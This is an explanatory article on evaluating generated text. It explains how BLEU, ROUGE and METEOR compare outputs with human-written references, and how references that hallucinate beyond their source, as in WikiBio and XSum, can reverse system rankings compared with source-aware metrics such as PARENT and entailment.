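# Measuring generated text against its source when the references contain hallucinations: BLEU and ROUGE compared with FactCC and BARTScore

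## Source, reference and output: how BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE score generated text

Natural language generation is the field of computer science that deals with programs that write text. Many of these programs work from a fixed input, such as a news article for a summariser, or a table or set of facts for a data-to-text system. Their output should convey the input and add nothing to it. Checking this by hand is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced the metric, that one large round of summary evaluation would take over 3,000 hours of human work. So researchers mostly use a formula, usually BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE, which scores the machine's text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input.

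BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE scores depend heavily on the human-written reference. If the reference contains information that is not in the source, these metrics compare the output with that information too. Newer metrics such as FactCC and BARTScore can compare the output with the source directly, and the two approaches sometimes rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Three texts about one house

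The *source* is the input that a system must describe or summarise. The *reference* is the human-written text that a dataset pairs with that source, and it serves as both the target in training and the standard for scoring. The *output*, also called the "hypothesis" or "candidate", is the text that the system generates.

A source can be a document, a table or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as relations between entities. One fact is a triple: subject, relation, object. Here is an invented graph with three of them:

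- (house, type, townhouse)
- (house, location, Clayton)
- (house, bedrooms, four)

Most language models read strings of text, so researchers turn the triples into *linearised input* by writing them out one after another, as in "house type townhouse, house location Clayton, house bedrooms four". *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) describes a format with a special marker before each subject, relation and object, and *GraSAME* (2024) adds another to tell the model that a graph follows. With or without markers, the string is very different from normal prose. *Deep Graph Convolutional Encoders for Structured Data to Text Generation* (2018) gives the triple (Aenir, precededBy, Castle), about two books, where a human writer would use the phrase "sequel to". Anything that compares a text with a linearised graph has to account for these differences.

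Now suppose that two people have described the house:

- Clean reference: "The townhouse in Clayton has four bedrooms."
- Noisy reference: "The townhouse in Clayton has four bedrooms and a spa bath."

The graph does not include a spa bath. A *noisy reference* contains claims that its source does not support, and real ones can be much noisier than this. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a graph of a house in Melbourne next to the advertisement that serves as its reference. The advertisement covers the features in the graph but adds information that the graph lacks, and it calls the house an "exclusive masterpiece".

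### Hallucination, faithfulness, factuality

A *hallucination* is content that the source does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) apply the word to any span of a summary that the document does not support, but they exempt paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination, such as "the townhouse has three bedrooms", contradicts the source. The source neither supports nor contradicts an *extrinsic* hallucination, such as the spa bath.

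The line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is a little blurry. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from, so they call one intrinsic if it misuses terms from the document. One of their systems called a politician a "former London mayoral candidate" when the article did not confirm that he had been one. They count this as intrinsic because the words came from the article, though a reader who thinks an intrinsic hallucination must contradict the article might well disagree.

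A text is *faithful* if it states only what the source supports, and *factual* if what it states is true of the world. If the house does have a spa bath, the noisy reference is factual but unfaithful. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. For instance, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source. They also disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept them in a summary if they make it better, whereas Ji and colleagues describe very low tolerance for any hallucination in summarisation and data-to-text work.

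### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. Its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). It measures closeness in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and is based on precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference.

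A plain count would be easy to cheat. The output "townhouse townhouse townhouse" would get full marks for single words, since each of its words is in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count. A word earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, which here gives 1/3. With clipped precisions p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

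The bracket and its exponent form a geometric mean. BP is the brevity penalty, which prevents a system from scoring well by producing only a few words that are almost certain to match. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With several references, r is the reference length closest to that of the output.

The output "This townhouse in Clayton has four bedrooms" shares six of its seven words with the clean reference, along with five of its six two-word sequences, four of its five three-word sequences and three of its four four-word sequences. The product of these four precisions is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81. Both texts have seven words, so BP is 1 and BLEU is 0.81. The precisions are the same against the noisy reference, but that reference has eleven words, so BP falls to 0.56 and BLEU to 0.46.

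Scoring single sentences with BLEU is, strictly speaking, a misuse, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set before it divides. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, point out that if one of the four precisions is zero for a sentence, their geometric mean is also zero, however good the rest of the sentence is.

### ROUGE

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries, and the name begins with "Recall-Oriented". Recall, unlike precision, is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains.

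ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

For the same output, ROUGE-1 (single words) is 6/7, or 0.86, against the clean reference and 6/11, or 0.55, against the noisy one. The noisy reference adds the four words "and a spa bath" to the denominator, and a system that states only what is in the graph cannot match them.

ROUGE-L does without a fixed n. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

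R = LCS / m  
P = LCS / n  
F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The F-score combines recall and precision, and β sets the balance between them. In the evaluations for which Lin built the package, β was so large that only recall mattered. Many later papers, including Maynez and colleagues', report F₁ (β = 1), which weights the two equally.

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L also counts matching words that are in the same order but not adjacent, so it gives 0.75 to the first candidate and 0.5 to the second, which reverses who killed whom.

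But meaning affects the scores only through word order. In the house example, the output "The townhouse in Clayton has three bedrooms" scores 6/7 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L against the clean reference. The correct sentence with "this" in place of "the" gets the same scores, because a wrong number of bedrooms and a harmless change of article each leave one word unmatched. BLEU does drop further for the wrong number, to 0.64, but only because of the word's position. "Three" has neighbours on both sides, so it breaks two word pairs, two triplets and two runs of four, while "this" starts the sentence and breaks one of each.

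### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR, also a machine translation metric, to fix what they saw as weaknesses in BLEU, above all its lack of recall. METEOR first pairs words in the output with words in the reference, using each word at most once. By default it makes three passes, pairing identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. If several sets of pairs are equally large, it picks the one with the fewest crossings when lines are drawn between paired words.

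From the paired words come a precision P and a recall R, and then a mean that leans strongly towards recall:

Fmean = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)

Word order comes in through a penalty. The procedure groups the paired words into the fewest possible chunks, a chunk being a stretch that runs in the same unbroken order in both texts:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³  
METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

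In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference has "then" before "spoke". All six output words match words in the reference, in two chunks. Precision is 1, recall is 6/7, Fmean is 0.87, and the penalty is under 0.02, which gives a METEOR score of 0.85.

*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version of METEOR that also matches paraphrases and gives partial credit for inexact matches (in English, 0.6 for a shared stem and 0.8 for a synonym). Its weights are tuned against human judgments, and for English they still favour recall, only slightly less than in 2005.

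Here are the scores of the one faithful output, "This townhouse in Clayton has four bedrooms":

| Metric | Clean reference | Noisy reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| METEOR (2005 formula) | 0.86 | 0.56 |

### What the formulas take for granted

None of the three formulas includes the source, so removing the graph would not change any score in the table. The metrics rely on good references instead. Papineni and colleagues explicitly list "good quality human reference translations" as one of BLEU's two ingredients, and Lin describes comparison with "ideal" summaries.

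Expecting an output to match a reference is reasonable for translation. As Li and colleagues observe, the source sentence already holds the complete meaning of its translation, so a competent reference has the same content as the source. A summary includes only some of the source's content. Two good summaries of one article can therefore pick different facts, and a faithful output can lose points for picking different facts from the reference. Extra references help with this and with differences in wording, but only if their writers worked from the source. BLEU lets an n-gram match any of the references, while ROUGE and METEOR keep the score from the best one.

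### Where noisy references come from

Often nobody wrote the reference to describe the source. Training a system takes many thousands of source-reference pairs, and finding them is cheaper than commissioning them. WikiBio, for example, pairs the fact box of each Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article, which need not contain the same facts. Other datasets start from the text. In AGENDA, the references are abstracts of scientific papers and software produced the graphs, which is why *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* calls the alignment loose.

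Spot checks of such pairs can miss hallucinations in the references. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, describe a check of EventNarrative, a dataset that pairs graphs of events with passages from Wikipedia. In a sample of 500, about 96% of the entities and relations in the graphs appeared in the text. This suggests that the references leave out little of what is in the graphs, but it doesn't measure how much they add.

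The other cause is that writers know things the source doesn't contain and have their own reasons to include them. Journalists introduce their articles with background that the article never repeats, and estate agents add details to help sell the house. Maynez and colleagues consider this natural, since people summarise in their own words and draw on their own knowledge. Dataset creators can avoid it by asking writers to describe only the data. WebNLG, a standard dataset of small graphs, comes close to this. According to Axelsson and Skantze, its 2020 English test set has 1,779 sets of one to seven triples, each with up to five human-written texts that express them.

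Noisy references harm a model during training, before its output is scored. Standard training pushes the output towards the reference, so a model trained on hallucinated references learns to hallucinate, as Hashem and colleagues explain. Noisy references are not the only cause of hallucination, though. Ji and colleagues cite work in which models hallucinated even when source and reference diverged very little.

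### How researchers test a metric

A metric is useful if its scores agree with people's judgments, and testing this is called *meta-evaluation*. The classic tool is a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for complete reversal. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's compares rankings, and Kendall's is based on how many pairs of items the metric and people put in the same order.

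A metric's correlation with human judgments depends heavily on whether researchers compare systems or single outputs. At *system level*, they average each system's scores and correlate the averages. At *example level*, they correlate the scores of single outputs, and a high correlation is harder to reach because the quirks of individual sentences no longer cancel out. On Chinese-to-English translation, Banerjee and Lavie measured a system-level correlation of 0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU. METEOR's correlation on single sentences was 0.331.

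System-level correlations can also rest on very few data points. Papineni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, based on three machine systems and two human translators. A high correlation is not so hard to get when two of the five translators are human.

BLEU's 0.99 correlation was with ratings from people who knew only English and could not have checked a translation against the Chinese. With bilingual judges, the correlation was 0.96. In Lin's tests of ROUGE, the judges scored how much of a human-written summary each machine summary covered. Agreement with them is good evidence that ROUGE tracks coverage of a reference, but they did not score faithfulness to the article.

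Tests of faithfulness metrics usually start with people reading each source and output and labeling the output faithful or unfaithful. One way to score a metric against these labels is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful outputs that the metric passes and the share of unfaithful outputs that it catches. This average is useful when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 outputs are faithful, a metric that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

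Balanced accuracy needs a threshold, a score above which an output counts as faithful, and many metrics have no obvious one. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of faithfulness metrics, therefore uses *ROC AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly picked faithful output scores higher than a randomly picked unfaithful one. If two faithful outputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the faithful output scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of such metrics across several tasks, recommends ROC AUC over correlations because it is easier to interpret and act on.

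Human annotators don't always agree on the labels. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three people annotated machine summaries. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity, was 0.58 for whether a summary was faithful and 0.39 for the type of error. Some of the disagreement between a metric and the human labels therefore comes from disagreement among the annotators.

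## WikiBio: how references that say more than the table reverse a ranking

The WikiBio dataset pairs 728,321 tables, taken from Wikipedia fact boxes, with the opening sentences of their articles. The average table has 12 filled fields and the average sentence has 26 words, according to *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019). *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) studies how the mismatch between table and sentence affects BLEU and ROUGE, starting with an example small enough to count by hand.

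### Three biographies of a drummer

The table describes Michael Dahlquist. It lists the dates and places of his birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument (drums). The reference and three made-up outputs all begin with his name, his dates in brackets and the words "was a drummer". They continue like this:

- Reference: "in the Seattle band Silkworm"
- Grateful Dead output: "in the California band Grateful Dead"
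- Short output: nothing more
- Seattle output: "from Seattle, Washington"

The reference is noisy because it mentions Silkworm, which is not in the table. The Grateful Dead output is clearly the worst, since it puts Dahlquist in the wrong band. Dhingra and colleagues consider the Seattle output the best because it is correct and covers more of the table than the short output.

Now count every word, number and punctuation mark as a token, leaving out the dash between the dates. The reference has 21 tokens. The Grateful Dead output has 22, and 19 of them match. All 16 tokens of the short output match. The Seattle output matches 17 of its 20 tokens, losing "from", "Washington" and a comma (it has three commas and the reference has two). With single words, the F₁ version of ROUGE is

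F₁ = 2 × matches / (tokens in the output + tokens in the reference)

The table below shows this count alongside the scores that Dhingra and colleagues report. Their own metric, PARENT, uses both the source table and the reference.

| Output | ROUGE-1 by hand | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Short | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Seattle | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

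The hand count puts the three outputs in exactly the wrong order. BLEU also puts the output with the invented band first. It puts the short output last because the brevity penalty multiplies that output's average n-gram precision of 0.95 by 0.75. The paper's ROUGE scores favour the short output. The paper doesn't name the ROUGE variant, but counting word pairs instead of single words gives 0.78, 0.80 and 0.72, which are close to the paper's scores and in the same order. Both counts put the best output last.

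### How a made-up phrase earns points

Since BLEU and ROUGE ignore the source, a faithful output gets credit only for matching the part of the reference that the source supports. If that share is s, then, apart from chance matches, a faithful output has a recall of at most s and an F₁ of at most 2s/(1 + s). In the example, a faithful output can't match "in", "the", "band" and "Silkworm", so its recall is at most 17/21, or 0.81. The Seattle output reaches this limit, but partly by chance, because its "Seattle" is a birthplace and the reference's "Seattle" is where the band comes from.

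*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) labels 23.8% of the words in references across WikiBio as hallucinated. That would put the ceiling at about 0.76 for recall and 0.86 for F₁. These figures are rough because the labels were assigned by software, which agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time.

If every system were faithful, noisy references would lower all the scores but mostly preserve the ranking. However, an unfaithful system can score above the ceiling for faithful systems by guessing what the reference contains.

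It is easy to work out when guessing pays. Suppose a system adds k tokens to an output and m of them match the reference. From the formula above, F₁ goes up whenever

m/k > F₁/2

where F₁ is the score before the addition. For the short output, F₁/2 is 0.43. The Grateful Dead phrase adds six tokens and matches three ("in", "the" and "band"), a rate of 0.5, so the score rises. "From Seattle, Washington" adds four tokens and matches one, a rate of 0.25, so the score falls. The false names themselves earn nothing. The points come from the ordinary words around them, which appear in almost any sentence about a musician in a band.

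The effect of noise therefore depends heavily on whether a system could have guessed it. This distinction is an inference from the formulas, and Dhingra and colleagues did not test it. "Silkworm" is unpredictable noise because no system will produce it from this table. Such noise mainly lowers the highest score a system can reach and makes scores vary from one reference to the next, though a large test set averages out much of that variation. Predictable noise, such as stock phrases, is noise that a system can learn from thousands of training references and then repeat whether or not the source supports it. It favours systems that hallucinate, and a larger test set doesn't correct this. Since F₁ can't exceed 1, including a guess that is right more than half the time always raises the expected score.

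Many WikiBio references contain both kinds. Rebuffel and colleagues give the example of a cyclist, Kian Emadi, whose table lacks the birth date and nationality that appear in the reference. The date is almost impossible to guess, but the word "born" and the brackets around the date can be guessed, and "British" is a reasonable guess for a rider on a team called Sky. Estate agents' stock phrases are predictable in the same way.

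*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) uses predictability to find hallucinated words in references. It compares two models trained on the same references, only one of which sees the tables. If a table gives a person's profession as writer and the reference calls them a "french writer", the model with the table predicts "writer" where the reference has "french", while the model without it gives some probability to a nationality. The method counts a word as a hallucination if the model without the table gives it a higher probability than the other model does, and the other model's top prediction is a different word.

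BLEU has no recall term, but its brevity penalty also lowers the scores of outputs shorter than the references. When outputs are much shorter, adding even an irrelevant word can raise the score. Inserting "banana" between "drummer" and the full stop in the short output raises its BLEU score from 0.707 to 0.714 (counting the dash this time, as the published scores seem to). The weaker brevity penalty slightly outweighs the drop in the precisions.

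### What people preferred

To see how much this matters for real systems, Dhingra and colleagues collected human judgments on 16 models. One filled in templates and two were plain neural networks. The other 13 were versions of a pointer-generator, a network that can copy words from its input. They differed in how they searched for a sentence and how strongly they favoured long ones.

The researchers sampled 1,100 tables and showed crowd workers eight pairs of texts for each, 8,800 comparisons in all. The workers picked the better summary of the table, considering how natural, faithful and informative it was. The instructions told them to penalize a text for any information that wasn't in the table, even if it was true or valuable. The researchers then used a statistical method to turn the preferences into one score per model, based on how often its texts won.

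The references were also included in these comparisons and scored 0.20, below the best system, the pointer-generator, at 0.40. BLEU and ROUGE therefore compared the outputs with texts that people liked less than some of those outputs. In a separate task, three workers judged whether each reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% contained something extra. This figure is uncertain because the workers often disagreed about what counts as a fair inference (Fleiss' kappa was 0.30), but it is roughly consistent with later work, in which annotators for Rebuffel and colleagues judged only 32% of WikiBio references fully factual.

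Dhingra and colleagues then correlated each metric with the human scores, once for four very different systems and once for the 13 versions of the pointer-generator:

| Metric | Compares the output with | Four different systems | 13 similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | reference | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| METEOR | reference | 0.697 | −0.079 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| BLEU-T | reference and table | 0.688 | 0.587 |
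| RG-F | table | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| PARENT-W | reference and table | 0.912 | 0.763 |

BLEU-T is BLEU with the table's values added as extra references. RG-F uses a second neural network to turn the output back into a table, then compares that table with the original. PARENT-W is the simpler of two versions of PARENT.

The right-hand column is more worrying because researchers often use metrics to choose between versions of one system. A correlation of −0.585 means that choosing settings by ROUGE score would tend to favor worse ones. Choosing by METEOR would be about as good as choosing at random. The correlations in the other column deserve less weight because they rest on only four systems, although Dhingra and colleagues resampled the tables 500 times to check their stability.

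### Rankings of published systems

The workers in that study gave one overall preference, which mixes faithfulness with style and coverage. People rated faithfulness separately in three later studies of WikiBio. In each of these, a system with one of the best BLEU scores was the least faithful.

Tian and colleagues had raters judge 500 outputs from each of eight systems. A system designed around the structure of tables had a BLEU score of 0.454, and raters found 66.4% of its outputs faithful. The most faithful system, at 86.8%, had the lowest BLEU score, 0.381. These raters were lenient, since they accepted anything that either the table or the reference supported, so a system wasn't penalized for producing a hallucination that was also in the reference. Filippova's raters instead accepted what the table or common knowledge supported. They passed only 41% of the same table-structure system's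 outputs, but 76% of the outputs from one of her own systems, which had a BLEU score of 0.365.

Rebuffel and colleagues found that the ranking of three systems completely reversed. "Hierarchical" is the system with the best BLEU score, "multi-branch" is their own design, and "filtered" is a standard network trained on truncated references. The estimates in the fourth column divide out the brevity penalty, using the average lengths in the paper (19.2 words for the references).

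| System | BLEU | Average words | BLEU without the penalty (estimate) | Judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.451 | 16.8 | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Multi-branch | 0.416 | 14.6 | 0.57 | 76.6% |
| Filtered | 0.347 | 12.0 | 0.63 | 86.1% |

Without the penalty, the order reverses and matches the human judges' ranking. The hierarchical system seems to have scored highest on BLEU because its sentences were closest in length to the references, which are padded with unsupported facts. Tian and colleagues similarly suspected that BLEU follows coverage more than faithfulness because its penalty favours long outputs. The same rough calculation on their eight systems gives the lowest estimate to the least faithful system (0.52) and the highest to the most faithful (0.65).

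The filtered system's lower BLEU score is fair to the extent that its short outputs left things out. It covered 4.07 cells of the table on average, compared with 4.45 for the hierarchical system. But omissions don't explain why the multi-branch system also had a lower BLEU score than the hierarchical one. It covered 4.46 cells, and people rated it more fluent and far more factual, so it was at least as good as the hierarchical system on everything the annotators measured.

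### How PARENT uses the table

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is *entailed* if a reader could reasonably infer it from the table. The metric still counts n-grams, but the table determines which ones matter.

The first step gives every n-gram g a weight w(g) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the table supports it. In PARENT-W, w(g) is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. "Drummer from Seattle" gets 2/3, because "from" is not in the table. PARENT-C instead uses the training data to estimate how often each word appears in a reference when a given word is in the table.

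The second step is entailed precision. Each n-gram in the output earns full credit if it is in the reference and w(g) if it is not:

Precision = total credit / number of n-grams in the output

Clipping and the geometric mean work as in BLEU. In the Dahlquist example, the Grateful Dead output still scores 19/22, or 0.86, on single words, because "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" are in neither the reference nor the table. The Seattle output rises from 17/20 to 19/20, because "Washington" and the extra comma are in the table. The short output scores 1.

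Recall has two parts. One compares the output with the reference, but counts each n-gram by its weight:

Reference recall = sum of w(g) over matched n-grams / sum of w(g) over all n-grams in the reference

PARENT removes the ceiling by giving "silkworm" a weight of 0, so an output loses nothing by leaving it out. The other part measures how much of the table the output covers. For each field, it finds the longest common subsequence of the field's value and the output, and divides its length by the length of the value. It then averages the results over all the fields. The Seattle output contains all of "Seattle, Washington" in order, so it gets 1 for that field. The other two outputs match only the comma and get 1/3.

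A weighted geometric mean combines the two parts:

Recall = (reference recall)^(1 − λ) × (table recall)^λ

Because PARENT multiplies table recall and reference recall, an output needs both to score well. A system that copies values out of the table without forming sentences does well on table recall but badly on reference recall. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two. By default, 1 − λ is the share of the table that the reference covers, so PARENT relies less on a reference that leaves out most of the table. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. PARENT then combines precision and recall into an F-score for each output, and a system's score is the average over the test set.

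Dhingra and colleagues checked that these parts are necessary. PARENT-W's correlation with human scores, averaged over the two groups of systems, is 0.838. Without the weights w(g) it falls to 0.168, and without table recall it falls to 0.328. Adding the table as an extra reference, as BLEU-T does, gives 0.638. They also report an average of 0.913 after tuning λ to the human scores, but they tuned and tested it on the same data, so that number is probably too high.

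A weakness of PARENT is that its precision gives full credit for any match with the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues justify this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce a word like "Silkworm" unless it is in the table. That is true of unpredictable noise, but it is a poor assumption for a nationality or a stock phrase, where a system can match the reference by hallucinating the same thing. Filippova raises this problem and adds that PARENT can miss a paraphrase of a table field such as "spouse", a word that hardly ever appears in the references.

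A system with good coverage can also get a high PARENT F-score despite being unfaithful. In Filippova's tests, the table-structure system had the best F-score, 0.528, although raters found it the least faithful. Its precision, 0.740, was the lowest of any system they saw. Tian and colleagues likewise found that PARENT's precision seemed to track faithfulness, while its recall seemed to track coverage. Precision is therefore more useful than the F-score for measuring hallucination.

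### Faithful references that leave too much out

Unsupported additions in the references don't seem to be BLEU's only problem. Dhingra and colleagues tested their effect by drawing subsets of WikiBio with different shares of fully supported references. Among the 13 similar systems, BLEU and BLEU-T correlated worst with human judgments when the subset contained only supported references.

The researchers found that those references tend to leave out much of the table, which makes sense because a short, cautious sentence has fewer chances to include something unsupported. A system that correctly reports more of the table than such a reference loses points on BLEU, although people don't mind the extra facts. PARENT stayed stable across the subsets because it also measures recall against the table.

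This result means that hallucinated references can't fully explain the poor correlations on the full dataset. Removing every noisy reference would leave a cleaner test set, but it would still be misleading.

### Clean references and single outputs

For comparison, Dhingra and colleagues used existing human ratings of nine systems on WebNLG, which has much cleaner references. The ratings covered 223 sets of triples, with up to three references each, and judged grammar, fluency and semantics, meaning how well the text agrees with the triples.

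BLEU did much better here. Its correlation with the semantic ratings was 0.775, and its correlation with the grammar ratings, 0.858, was the highest of any metric. PARENT-W still did best on semantics, at 0.887, followed by PARENT-C at 0.877. Averaged over all three ratings, PARENT-C's correlation was slightly higher than BLEU's (0.846 to 0.815). The paper gives METEOR and ROUGE identical correlations on every rating, including 0.576 for semantics. This looks like a copying mistake, so both metrics' figures are best ignored.

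Which version of PARENT is better depends on the dataset. PARENT-W was clearly better on WikiBio's four different systems (0.912 to 0.776), and PARENT-C was better overall on WebNLG, where texts paraphrase the data more. PARENT-C may also do worse on WikiBio because it learns its weights from pairs of tables and references, so it could learn to treat common hallucinations as supported.

These results are all system-level, and PARENT is much weaker on single outputs. When Dhingra and colleagues used the metrics to predict which of two WikiBio texts a worker had preferred, PARENT-C was right 60.6% of the time, PARENT-W 59.8% and BLEU 55.6%, compared with 50% for chance. The texts often differed only slightly, and a single worker judged each pair, so even a perfect metric would have missed some of these preferences. Still, PARENT is too unreliable to decide whether one particular biography is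 better than another.

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) found the same weakness with a different set of ratings. On WikiBio, PARENT's correlation with semantic ratings of single outputs was 0.095 and BLEU's was 0.081, neither statistically significant. On WebNLG, the figures were 0.640 and 0.514. Noisy references are one reason for the gap, but the WikiBio tables are also larger, and the systems tested on them were newer and more fluent.

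PARENT was still in use in 2024, when *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* used it to measure how informative the texts of 12 language models were. Li and colleagues' survey describes a variant, PARENT-T, that drops the reference and computes both precision and recall against the table. A system then can't raise its score by guessing details in the reference that the table doesn't support, but its text is also no longer compared with a human-written sentence.

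Larger models have not made noisy references harmless either. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) fine-tuned 12 models on five datasets and found that they were typically less consistent where references diverged more from the data. Some of this inconsistency could come from the measurement. They describe checking outputs against the reference as the usual practice in this field, and that check makes a faithful output look inconsistent whenever the reference is noisy.

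The gap between matching a reference and being faithful also appears on ToTTo, a table-to-text dataset in which human annotators cleaned the test references. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), models based on LLaDA, a language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, had much higher BLEU and ROUGE scores than the conventional models tested. But the study concludes that scores against a reference are not enough to judge faithfulness.

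## XSum: reference summaries that go beyond the article

Most reference summaries in XSum, one of the most widely used datasets of news summaries, include information that isn't in the article. A biographer's sentence easily goes beyond a table with 12 fields, because the table leaves out most of a person's life. A news article contains far more, so a one-sentence summary of it should rarely need outside information.

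### A first sentence as a summary

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) introduced XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. This sentence has its own label in the web page's code, as *What is this Article about?* (2019) explains, so a program can extract it. The sentence is used as the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the source. A system can't do well by copying, because 36% of the words in the references and 83% of the word pairs don't appear in the source.

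XSum uses a news article's first sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source, but the journalist wrote them to be read together. News articles tend to give a person's full name and role once, at the start, and only a surname after that. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), the source mentions "Ms Wood", and only the reference identifies her as Leanne Wood, the leader of Plaid Cymru. In another, from *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022), the source begins with "Archibald, 22, dominated the event", and the reference supplies her first name, the championships and the city. These details are in the complete articles and become hallucinations only when XSum splits the articles.

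### What the annotators marked

Maynez and colleagues collected the reference summary and the outputs of four systems for each of 500 articles from the test set. One system was a pointer-generator, the type of copying network in the WikiBio study, and another was a convolutional network. The other two were Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and one of them started from BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of text. The researchers dropped a fifth system, based on GPT, because of its poor automatic scores, although their study went on to show that those scores measure faithfulness poorly.

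Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article, marked every unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word, so the percentages below are probably too low. The last column gives the share of all summaries that were hallucinated but true, according to a second round of checks using Wikipedia and Google.

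| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 30.0 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional | 30.9 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer | 32.3 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer from BERT | 38.4 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| References | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

Hallucinations are about as common in the references as in the systems' outputs, and extrinsic hallucinations appear in a larger share of the references than of any system's outputs. Intrinsic hallucinations, however, are more than twice as common in the outputs as in the references. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to the systems' poor understanding of the document, so noisy references don't fully explain the systems' hallucinations.

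### ROUGE, BERTScore and entailment

ROUGE scores the most faithful system highest on XSum, unlike on WikiBio, but it is much less useful for judging single summaries. For an article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, the pointer-generator's output begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The first name, the party and the result are all wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 score is 45.7, far above that system's average of 30.0.

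Maynez and colleagues measured how well the scores of single summaries correlated with the annotators' judgments (Spearman's coefficient, without its sign):

| Metric | Compares the output with | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | source | 0.044 | 0.027 |
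| Entailment | source | 0.431 | 0.264 |

BERTScore compares contextual word representations instead of requiring exact word matches, so a synonym can earn credit. It still does no better than ROUGE-1, because more flexible matching doesn't help much when the reference summary is unfaithful to the article.

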